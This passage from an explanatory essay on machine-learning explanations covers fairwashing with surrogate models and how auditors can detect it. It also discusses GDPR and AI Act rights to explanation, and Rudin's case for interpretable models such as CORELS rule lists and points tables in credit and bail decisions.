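Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the black box give different outputs. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable outputs, *K* is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. The company uses β to set how much a small gap matters compared with fidelity. Compare a list that matches the lender's model on 95% of people and shows the full 30-point gap with the fairwashed list above, which has the same length. Without the length penalty, their sums are 0.05 and 0.10 when β is 0, so the program selects the first list. When β is 0.5, the sums are 0.175 and 0.10,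 so it selects the second. After finding the best list, the program forbids one of that list's conditions and searches again, repeating this until the company has a collection of lists to choose from.

The researchers trained a random forest as the black box for each of two datasets. They tried 12 settings of β and λ, generated 50 lists for each, and chose the list with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved the gap.

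| | Adult Income (US census, 1994) | ProPublica's Florida records |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 32,561 | 6,167 |
| Output | Earns more than $50,000 | Will reoffend within two years |
| Groups compared by | Gender | Race |
| Black box's gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Chosen surrogate's gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Surrogate's fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, an audit tool that ranks features by their influence on a model's output. Gender ranked second for the census black box and last for its surrogate. For the Florida records, race fell from fifth in the black box to 13th in the surrogate. Showing the Florida surrogate would be risky, however, because it disagrees with the black box for about a quarter of the people.

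The researchers tested outcome rationalization on 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods were unfair, meaning that the gap exceeded 0.05 among the people most similar to each woman. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list for every one of them that gave her the same output as the black box and had no gap. This is easier than it sounds, because fidelity here means only agreement about that one woman. A list that rejected everybody in her neighbourhood would treat men and women equally and would agree with the black box about her.

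### Hiding the use of race

LaundryML shrinks the gap by giving some people different outputs from the original model's. The surrogates in Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2020) reproduce nearly all of the model's outputs but are built on different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. If a model uses a prohibited feature, and an acceptable feature always has the same value, a rule based on the acceptable feature gives identical outputs. Real features rarely match this exactly, but several together, such as postcode and income, may be enough to infer race.

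To test whether such surrogates would mislead people, they recruited 47 law students as domain experts. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and 31 had some familiarity. The students first marked which of the 37 features in US court records on about 32,000 defendants released on bail a model should and shouldn't use. Most objected to race and gender. The features they most wanted were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

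Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could also measure how people reacted to seeing it directly. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
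|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the wanted features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the last surrogate made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. That multiple is fragile because each group had only about ten students. The lower trust rate, 9.1%, is probably one student out of eleven, and a second "yes" would have halved the multiple. Still, a jump from about one in ten to nearly nine in ten is hard to attribute to chance. Trust rose even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

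The remaining six students could question the explanation tool, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and questioning the tool helps only if the model's owner hasn't tampered with it.

### New people and new models

An auditor might hope to detect fairwashing by checking whether a surrogate tailored to one group of complainants fails on others. In their first experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed a slight loss of fidelity outside the suing group. They investigated this further in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), using four datasets, four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four definitions of fairness.

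They first confirmed that fairwashing was easy. Logistic regression surrogates that displayed less than half of the black box's unfairness kept fidelity above 92% on the census data, 96% on a bank's marketing records, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on Taiwanese credit card records. Their fidelity was only slightly lower than that of surrogates fitted without any attempt to look fair. Then they tested the surrogates on people outside the suing group. The trade-off between fidelity and displayed unfairness was similar, so a secret second group of complainants would expose only a fraction of the fairwashed surrogates.

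Companies also update their models, and an old surrogate might not fit the new one. But a surrogate for a neural network trained on the census data, with a fidelity of 95%, matched three other kinds of model on 93 to 95% of people. Models trained on the same data often agree with one another, so this isn't surprising. It does mean that a company could keep using an old fairwashed surrogate after replacing the model. (In some other combinations the surrogate didn't transfer.)

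Since fidelity gives so little warning of fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much choice the company had. They compute the range of unfairness displayed by all surrogates of one type that imitate the black box well. Suppose rule lists with at least 90% fidelity to the lender's model can display any gap from 10 to 30 points. The lender's 10-point list is then weak evidence about its model, and the auditor should ask why the lender picked the lowest figure. If the range were 25 to 30 points, the lender would have had little room to mislead. In the experiments, the range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS. The range measures the risk of fairwashing but can't show that a company chose its surrogate dishonestly.

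### Comparing mistakes by group

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, examined a surrogate's mistakes for evidence that it was chosen dishonestly. The table applies their idea to the lender. The honest surrogate is invented. It is wrong about 10% of each kind of applicant and has the same fidelity as the fairwashed one.

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
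|---|---|---|
| Refuses men whom the black box approved | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Approves men whom the black box refused | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Refuses women whom the black box approved | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Approves women whom the black box refused | 7 of 70 | 10 of 70 |
| Total approved | 58 men, 34 women | 50 men, 40 women |
| Displayed gap | 24 points | 10 points |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

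Even the honest surrogate understates the 30-point gap. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}}=\text{gap}_{\text{black box}}\times(T-F)$$

where *T* is the share of the black box's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and *F* is the share of its refusals that the surrogate approves. Here *T* is 0.9 and *F* is 0.1, so the surrogate displays 30 × 0.8 = 24 points. A surrogate can display the full gap only if it makes no mistakes or makes different ones in the two groups. Some understatement is therefore normal when a simple surrogate imitates an unfair model, and it isn't proof of bad faith.

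Fairwashed surrogates differ in making opposite mistakes in the two groups. The lender's surrogate refuses too many men and approves too many women. The researchers' test, FRAUD-Detect, calculates the error rates for each group and raises an alarm when the distance between the two sets, measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler divergence, passes a threshold. The auditor needs the complainants' data, the decisions they received and permission to query the surrogate, but no access to the black box. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the displayed gap quadrupled the divergence.

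They also tested a company that knows about the test and looks for a surrogate that passes it. One COMPAS model had a gap of 0.214. With a detection threshold of 0.2, the company could avoid detection with a surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate it could find that avoided detection showed a gap of 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues call their detector robust based on such results, but even the stricter threshold let the company hide half the gap. A lower threshold would catch more fairwashing, but it would also accuse honest companies whose surrogates happen to make uneven mistakes.

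An auditor who can run this test already has the decisions and knows each complainant's gender or race, so she could compare approval rates directly, as with Slack's COMPAS rule. But most people who complain were refused, so their approval rates may not be representative of other applicants. FRAUD-Detect is more useful for showing that the company chose its surrogate to mislead.

### When the company also controls the decisions

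Comparing approval rates works only if the auditor sees the real decisions. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider an auditor who queries an interface that the company provides for audits. The company could run a fair model behind that interface and a discriminatory one for its customers. If the answers pass the fairness test, she has nothing to compare them with, however many queries she sends.

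Their solution is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see on the public site. The two sources rarely match exactly. The public site may not state a person's gender, for instance, so the auditor guesses it from first names, and in their experiment such guesses were right 94.2% of the time. If the company is honest, about seven of 127 cross-checks should disagree because of wrong guesses. If it has altered 10% of the answers, about 19 should disagree. On the census data, 127 cross-checks in a total of 750 queries detected manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the guesses with independent data such as a census, because a company that supplied the figure could exaggerate the error rate to hide its alterations.

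Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that the threat is "not theoretical". They cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These cases show why a second source matters. But a discrepancy may be an error, and neither case establishes that a company meant to deceive an auditor.

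### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, but a company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person bring in a human, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the preamble, which is one reason Wachter and her colleagues could argue in 2017 that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation.

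The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since read Article 15 more generously, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her finances insufficient. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which an Austrian court found too little for her to understand her score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU had ruled in 2023 that scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. A company that only supplies such a score therefore can't avoid Article 15 by pointing out that someone else made the decision.

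A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency must disclose, and appointed an expert. The expert's list of what to disclose included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to the woman for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court thought she could not check the agency's account without all this.

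The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

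A fairwashed surrogate also provides a description of procedure and principles, and an applicant who receives one cannot test it. Data protection authorities are better placed, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work. Garcia Bourrée's proof assumes an auditor who can only send queries, but an authority that can obtain the formula is not limited to queries.

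Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for a person to ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in a decision that significantly affects her to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications. It is less clear when the right takes effect. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that a 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally it has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, and it is doubtful whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

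### Opposed interests

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations are the wrong tool for such laws. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model or a company developing skin cancer software with doctors, everyone wants the explanation to be right. In an adversarial setting, such as a refused loan, the bank knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

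Explainers often disagree, so the bank can also choose among many explanations, and there is usually no true one for an outsider to check them against. The bank can mislead an applicant just by choosing which true statement to give her. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a company can exploit having several valid counterfactuals. Suppose the applicant would have got the loan with £15,000 more income, and would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank can tell her only about the income. Anyone who reruns the model with the higher income will confirm the statement but won't discover the discrimination.

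Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside auditor can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision. An auditor with enough access to test more wouldn't need the explanation, because they would learn more from the decisions. But auditors aren't the only people who receive explanations. A loan applicant who learns which of her data the bank used can correct a wrong entry, such as a payment she didn't miss, even if the rest of the explanation is slanted.

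Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data, and they accept that the same methods are useful in cooperative settings. They conclude that neither explanations nor regulation can completely remove the discretion of a company that uses a black box. They write that anyone unwilling to allow this discretion would have to forbid the black box and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models, which is close to what Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions.

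## Why not explain a black box when the stakes are high?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that companies choosing explanations to suit themselves are only part of the problem, and that nobody should rely on an explained black box for a high-stakes decision even if everyone involved is honest. She made this argument in a paper released as a preprint in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019.

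Rudin's argument is about decisions in which a mistake does lasting harm. Rudin and Carlson (2019) point out in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that a program that recognises handwriting or picks advertisements can make mistakes regularly without doing much damage. A single mistake about bail can free a dangerous person, and one about a home loan can turn away a reliable borrower.

The case has four main premises:

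- An explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, so any other explanation is sometimes wrong.
- Explanations leave out how the model uses its information.
- A judge can't sensibly combine outside facts with an opaque score.
- Developers have to debug two models instead of one.

Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her premises cover only the drawbacks of explaining a black box, so her conclusion also depends on having an interpretable model that is about as accurate. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box.

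### ProPublica's surrogate

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases. Because the surrogate misrepresents the black box on the other 10%, she concludes that we can't trust the surrogate and therefore can't trust the black box either.

Someone who sees both models' outputs can catch some of these errors. If the surrogate approves a borrower whom the black box refused, it doesn't explain the refusal. The error is much harder to notice when both models refuse her for different reasons.

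Rudin's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. By her account, ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the surrogate even after controlling for age and criminal history, and then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin and Carlson object that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and that machine-learning methods that account for this find no evidence for the accusation.

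An invented example shows how a surrogate can use race when the black box doesn't. Suppose a secret formula gives 8 points to 20-year-old defendants and 2 points to older ones, whatever their race. There are 100 defendants in each age group, and most of the 20-year-olds are black.

| Age | Black defendants | White defendants | Real score | Surrogate's score if black | Surrogate's score if white |
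|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

A straight line can't follow the sudden drop after age 20. The best linear fit makes up part of the difference by adding 1.1 points for being black. If the surrogate could give each age its own score, it would add nothing for race.

The formula still gives black defendants an average of 6 points and white defendants 2.7, because more of the black defendants are young. A formula can therefore treat the groups differently without using race, and Rudin's objection concerns only whether race is used. It doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of the predictions with what defendants later did. Rudin says it is "entirely possible" that COMPAS ignores race, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

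Publishing the COMPAS formula would settle the question. Rudin infers from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't secret. Her example is therefore strong evidence against secrecy, but weaker evidence against public models that are too complicated to follow, since anyone with a copy of such a model could change a defendant's race and run it again. She would like people to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

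### Does "sometimes wrong" mean "not to be trusted"?

Useful scientific models are also approximations. Engineers design bridges with Newton's laws, which are slightly wrong, and people still trust the bridges. Physicists know when Newton's laws fail, such as near the speed of light, and can calculate the size of the error.

Users of a surrogate rarely know where it fails. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that surrogates tend to be less accurate near a model's decision boundary, where a small change in the input would reverse the output. People are most likely to want an explanation in these cases. As an invented example, suppose a surrogate matches a lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 50 mismatches are among the 100 applicants closest to the cut-off. Its fidelity is 95% overall but 60% for those 100.

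Whether an approximation is good enough depends on its use. A developer who wants to know roughly which features drive a model can learn a lot from a surrogate that is right 95% of the time. But a rejected applicant needs an explanation of her own case, and she can't tell whether it is among the 5% that the surrogate gets wrong.

An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. Sokol and Vogt (2023) point out in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a counterfactual explanation is true of the black box even though it describes only one case. If the lender's model would have approved the applicant with £15,000 more income, saying so is accurate. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore true of surrogates that imitate the whole model, but not of every post-hoc explanation.

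Her distrust of the explanation doesn't justify her distrust of the black box either, because a hospital can compare a model's predictions with what happened to its patients without explaining the model.

### What explanations leave out

Saliency maps, such as the matching ones for "husky" and "flute", don't reveal how a network uses the parts of an image they highlight, but they can sometimes expose a fault. Rudin describes a network for x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of machine, not the patient. She concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Rudin and Carlson also accept that explanations sometimes show that a network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the picture. An incomplete explanation can therefore justify rejecting a model, but it can't show that the model is sound.

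Judges face a related problem when they have information the model doesn't use. Rudin reports that the COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to combine that with the score themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing.

She contrasts this with a points table that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Its five lines add points for past arrests and for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtract a point for being 40 or over. A total of 1 point means a 50.0% risk, and 2 points mean 73.1%. A judge can see at once that the current crime isn't in the table, so she should consider it separately. She can also see that youth is already included and avoid counting it twice.

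But the table doesn't show her how much to add for a serious crime. A list of inputs would have shown her that COMPAS ignores the current charge, even if the formula stayed secret. People also may not use what they can see. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment experiments, people who could see the model were no better at overriding a bad prediction than people with a black box, and sometimes worse.

### Two models and 130 inputs

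If an explanation looks odd, the fault may be in the black box, the explainer or both. Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that assigned scanning protocols in neuroradiology. Its developers used gradients to mark the most important words. Deleting those words sharply reduced the model's performance, which suggested that the explanation was right. But experts found that the explanation often missed the decisive clinical facts and gave too much weight to generic terms. The results don't show whether the model relied on the wrong words, the explanation misidentified the words the model used, or the deletion test missed other words that mattered.

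Rudin also objects to the number of facts that some models need. COMPAS uses more than 130, and people type them in by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of forms with at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, as Rudin assumes, a form with only three entries would contain an error about 3% of the time. Many errors would leave the score unchanged. But she cites evidence that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes decided who got bail. Two people with identical histories can therefore receive different decisions.

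This argument supports models with few inputs more than it supports interpretable models. An interpretable model with 130 inputs would be just as prone to typing errors, although a defendant who could see how each entry affected his score could more easily spot the errors that mattered.

### The incentive to keep models secret

Rudin thinks simple models work as well as black boxes, and she blames the business model for the fact that courts still pay for COMPAS. She reports that a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, but nobody can charge a licence fee for rules that simple. A secret formula with few inputs is also easy to reconstruct from its outputs, so its owner has a reason to make it complicated.

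The company also doesn't suffer the consequences of its mistakes. A prisoner may spend extra years in jail because of a typing error, while the company that designed the form loses nothing. Rudin compares this to the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a secret model by the company BreezoMeter, which rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. According to Rudin, the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer, and the public will never find out what went wrong with BreezoMeter's model.

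Some people defend secrecy because it stops applicants from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score is hard to game, since whatever raises a credit score should also make the borrower more creditworthy. That is a reasonable design goal, but borrowers can still game existing scores, for example by getting higher credit limits, as Lipton notes.

Secrecy is one obstacle to using interpretable models. Another is that they take more computation and subject knowledge to build, and many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions this extra work costs less than a flawed model.

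### Two proposals for lawmakers

The stricter of two rules Rudin proposes for high-stakes decisions would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such cases could then count as false advertising. Developers could be paid once for an interpretable model and release it to the public, which she thinks would attract academics and charitable foundations. She expects the rule to end sales of models that predict reoffending, and possibly of credit scoring models. But she warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would benefit society.

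The weaker rule would allow black boxes but require anyone who introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of transparency, and sellers would at least have to try interpretable methods.

Neither rule would have prevented the use of the pneumonia networks of the 1990s. They were more accurate than logistic regression, so the ban would not have applied unless someone had found a stronger interpretable model. Under a reporting rule, the hospital would have seen that the networks were more accurate. The project team rejected them anyway, for fear of hidden patterns like the one about asthma.

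The weaker rule also relies on sellers to test their competition fairly. Rudin complains that researchers put little effort into tuning the methods they compare their own work with, which makes the differences look larger than they are. A seller would have an even stronger reason to neglect the competing methods, so an independent body would probably have to run the comparison.

### Accuracy before explanation

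In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

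London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, doctors should first ask whether a method works. If an opaque model detects more disease than a simple one, choosing the simple one leads to more deaths unless it has another benefit that makes up for the loss. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Rudin and London disagree less than this phrase suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy, so he has no reason to object to an interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box. Rudin would ban the black box only when such a model exists. Their main dispute is about how often one does.

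The comparison with drugs also has a limit. Aspirin relieves pain in much the same way in every hospital, but a network that relies on the word "portable" may fail wherever the x-ray machines are different. A hospital therefore has to test a model again when its equipment or patients change.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanation but reach London's conclusion. They describe how current methods can fail and cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on new cases from the same source) and external (on cases from elsewhere). They consider validation a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability for models used in clinics.

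Validating the networks' predictions would not have caught the asthma problem. Other hospitals probably also sent asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, so the predictions would have looked accurate there too. The danger came from using the predictions to decide whom to send home, and testing that decision would have put patients at risk. London asks for tests of a method's practical merits, a stricter standard than accurate prediction, but such tests are slow and expensive.

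*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies to the critics in medicine. It accepts some of their concerns but argues that explainable AI is the main tool against loss of control, which clinical validation alone can't prevent. The pneumonia project supports the point about clinical validation, but it gives less support to post-hoc explanation, because the team found the asthma pattern in a rule that people could read directly.

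Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* presents two rivals to post-hoc explanation. One is Rudin's interpretability by design, and the other is reliabilism, which bases trust on a record of reliable results. The two are compatible, since a hospital can test an interpretable model as rigorously as an opaque one.

### Transparent to whom?

Sokol and Vogt agree that post-hoc surrogates are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions, but argue that transparency is "necessary but insufficient" for understanding. As Lipton also warned, nobody can follow an oversized decision tree as a whole, even if each question in it is readable. A linear model with few features is no easier to understand if those features are numbers from another network that mean nothing to people.

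Even a small decision tree can mislead people. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people shown a picture of a tree tended to pick the feature in the top question as the most important, though it isn't always. Suppose a tree first asks whether a defendant is under 26, then rates younger defendants high-risk if they have more than two past offences and older ones if they have more than three. Age is the top question, but the number of offences alone determines the rating for everyone except people with exactly three.

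A large transparent model can still give short explanations. Rudin imagines a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The lender needs to show an applicant only one rule that applied to her, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. A program produces this explanation after the decision, so it is literally post-hoc, but it comes from the model itself and is true. Sokol and Vogt therefore think the source of an explanation matters more than its timing. An explanation from the model's own rules is reliable in a way that one from a separate surrogate isn't.

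Sokol and Vogt also ask who is supposed to understand the model. In practice, engineers and specialists usually judge whether a model is interpretable in Rudin's sense, and a defendant may understand neither the model nor the explanation. Sokol and Vogt still consider her type of model the best suited to high-stakes decisions, so they add a requirement to her position rather than reject it. Her proposed rules compare only accuracy, so a seller could meet them with a model that no defendant can follow.

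### Certified instead of explained

In February 2026 Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers including Ghassemi and Karimi, proposed ending the use of post-hoc explanations to win users' trust. They thank Rudin for comments and turn her first premise into what they call a paradox. A surrogate that fully matches the black box makes the black box unnecessary, while one that doesn't requires a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

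The first half repeats Rudin's argument, but the second half is weak. Someone with an imperfect surrogate can run it and the black box on the same cases and count the disagreements, without a third model. The count measures only fidelity, so it doesn't show whether the two models reach their outputs in the same way, but that is a practical difficulty rather than a logical contradiction.

Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work in place of explanations for users:

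- *Interactive AI*: specialists take part in developing a system, test its outputs and certify it. Review panels, standard tests for each field and records of past accuracy would support them.
- *AI epistemology*: researchers work out when an AI system's output counts as scientific evidence, with rules for replication and for proving a claim false.
- *User-sensible AI*: developers adapt systems to particular groups, with a professional such as a doctor or a child-development specialist as the intermediary.
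- *Model-centred interpretability*: developers keep tools such as LIME and SHAP for debugging, but don't present the results to users as reasons for a decision.

Under this plan, a patient would rely on a certified system much as she relies on a prescription. Afroogh and colleagues use the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have taken safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Like London, they would accept a black box that has passed its tests, though they say simple, understandable models could be preferable where those models perform adequately.

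Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that certification could create bottlenecks, import the biases of a profession, fall under the control of powerful interests and favour people with access to experts. They also cite a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that came with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. Afroogh and colleagues present this as a failure of explanation, but the clinicians also failed to catch the system's mistakes, which is the job that interactive AI would give experts. Formal panels with time and test data might do better than clinicians working case by case, but the paper reports no trial of such a panel.

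Certification would also do little for the refused loan applicant. She could learn from it that the lender's model is usually right, but not whether the lender had wrongly recorded her as missing a payment.

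## Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so the effect of her rule depends on how often that happens. Many people assume it is rare. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, an article from the think tank Brookings, describes such a trade-off as common, particularly with neural networks.

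Rudin replied that DARPA's chart, whose axes have no units, was not based on data. A real version would be hard to draw fairly because someone would have to choose which algorithms to compare, and comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would favor the network. She added that removing parts of a complex model until it predicts worse does create a trade-off, but analysts don't build simple models that way.

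### What Rudin claims

Her main claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, in practice tables with columns a person can understand, such as age, income or number of past arrests. She writes that once analysts have prepared such data properly, complex classifiers, such as deep networks and random forests, often do not differ significantly in performance from much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and rule lists. Changing the settings of one algorithm can matter more than switching to another. She accepts that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy for images and speech, where the raw features are pixels or sound files. Rudin and Carlson go further, saying that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep network.

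Rudin also argues that reading a model helps analysts improve the data for the next one. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text repair tickets, results from a new manhole inspection program and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. Rudin gives no figure for the gain, and this is a single project that she worked on herself.

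Inspecting and correcting a model doesn't always raise its measured accuracy. In the pneumonia records, for example, patients with asthma died less often than other patients. An expert who removes this effect from the model makes it safer for deciding whom to send home, but the model may then predict those records slightly worse.

### Searching for a short rule list

Older programs for building decision trees add one condition at a time, keep whichever looks best at that moment and then prune the result. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. When such a tree predicts badly, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the search or in the restriction to simple models. She therefore wants programs that find the best simple model, and states the problem as

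$$\min_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f)$$

Here *F* is a family of models, such as all rule lists, and the sum divided by *n* is the share of past cases that model *f* gets wrong. Size can be the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

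In an invented example, a list of three rules is wrong about 330 of 1,000 past defendants, a list of four rules about 325, and a list of 40 rules about 250. Each list's total is its error rate plus λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01 the totals are 0.36, 0.365 and 0.65, so the three-rule list has the lowest. With λ at 0.001 they are 0.333, 0.329 and 0.29, so the 40-rule list does. The 40-rule list may still do no better on new defendants, since a long list can fit chance patterns in the old records.

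There are too many possible rule lists to try them all. With 100 possible conditions, each leading to either prediction, there are about 15 million lists of three rules and more than 10<sup>23</sup> lists of ten. CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that Rudin developed with others, avoids checking most of them. According to seminar slides from appliedAI, it uses branch and bound, a method that discards whole groups of candidates at once. If the best list so far totals 0.36, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 350 of the 1,000 defendants, every list that starts with those two rules will total at least 0.37, so the program can skip them all. According to the slides, the limiting factor is the number of features.

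On the Broward County records, CORELS took less than a minute to find this list and prove that no other had a lower total:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three past offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

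The list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of mistake. The list's faults are also easy to see. A 19-year-old man with no record counts as a future offender, while a woman of the same age and record doesn't, and a defence lawyer could challenge that rule in court. (Rudin describes the use of gender as optional.)

Matching COMPAS doesn't show that the list matches the best possible black box, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning. Rudin cites other studies which found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

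### Points tables

Some officials prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. A points table gives them one by adding up a few whole numbers, and people have designed such tables by hand for about a century. Ernest Burgess's 1928 table counted being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner, so a model can be easy to read and still be unjust.

A program called RiskSLIM produced the table that Rudin recommends to judges. The table scores people on their past arrests and their age at release. They get one point for having two or more past arrests, another for a longer record and a third for an arrest under a local ordinance.

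| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest within three years | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

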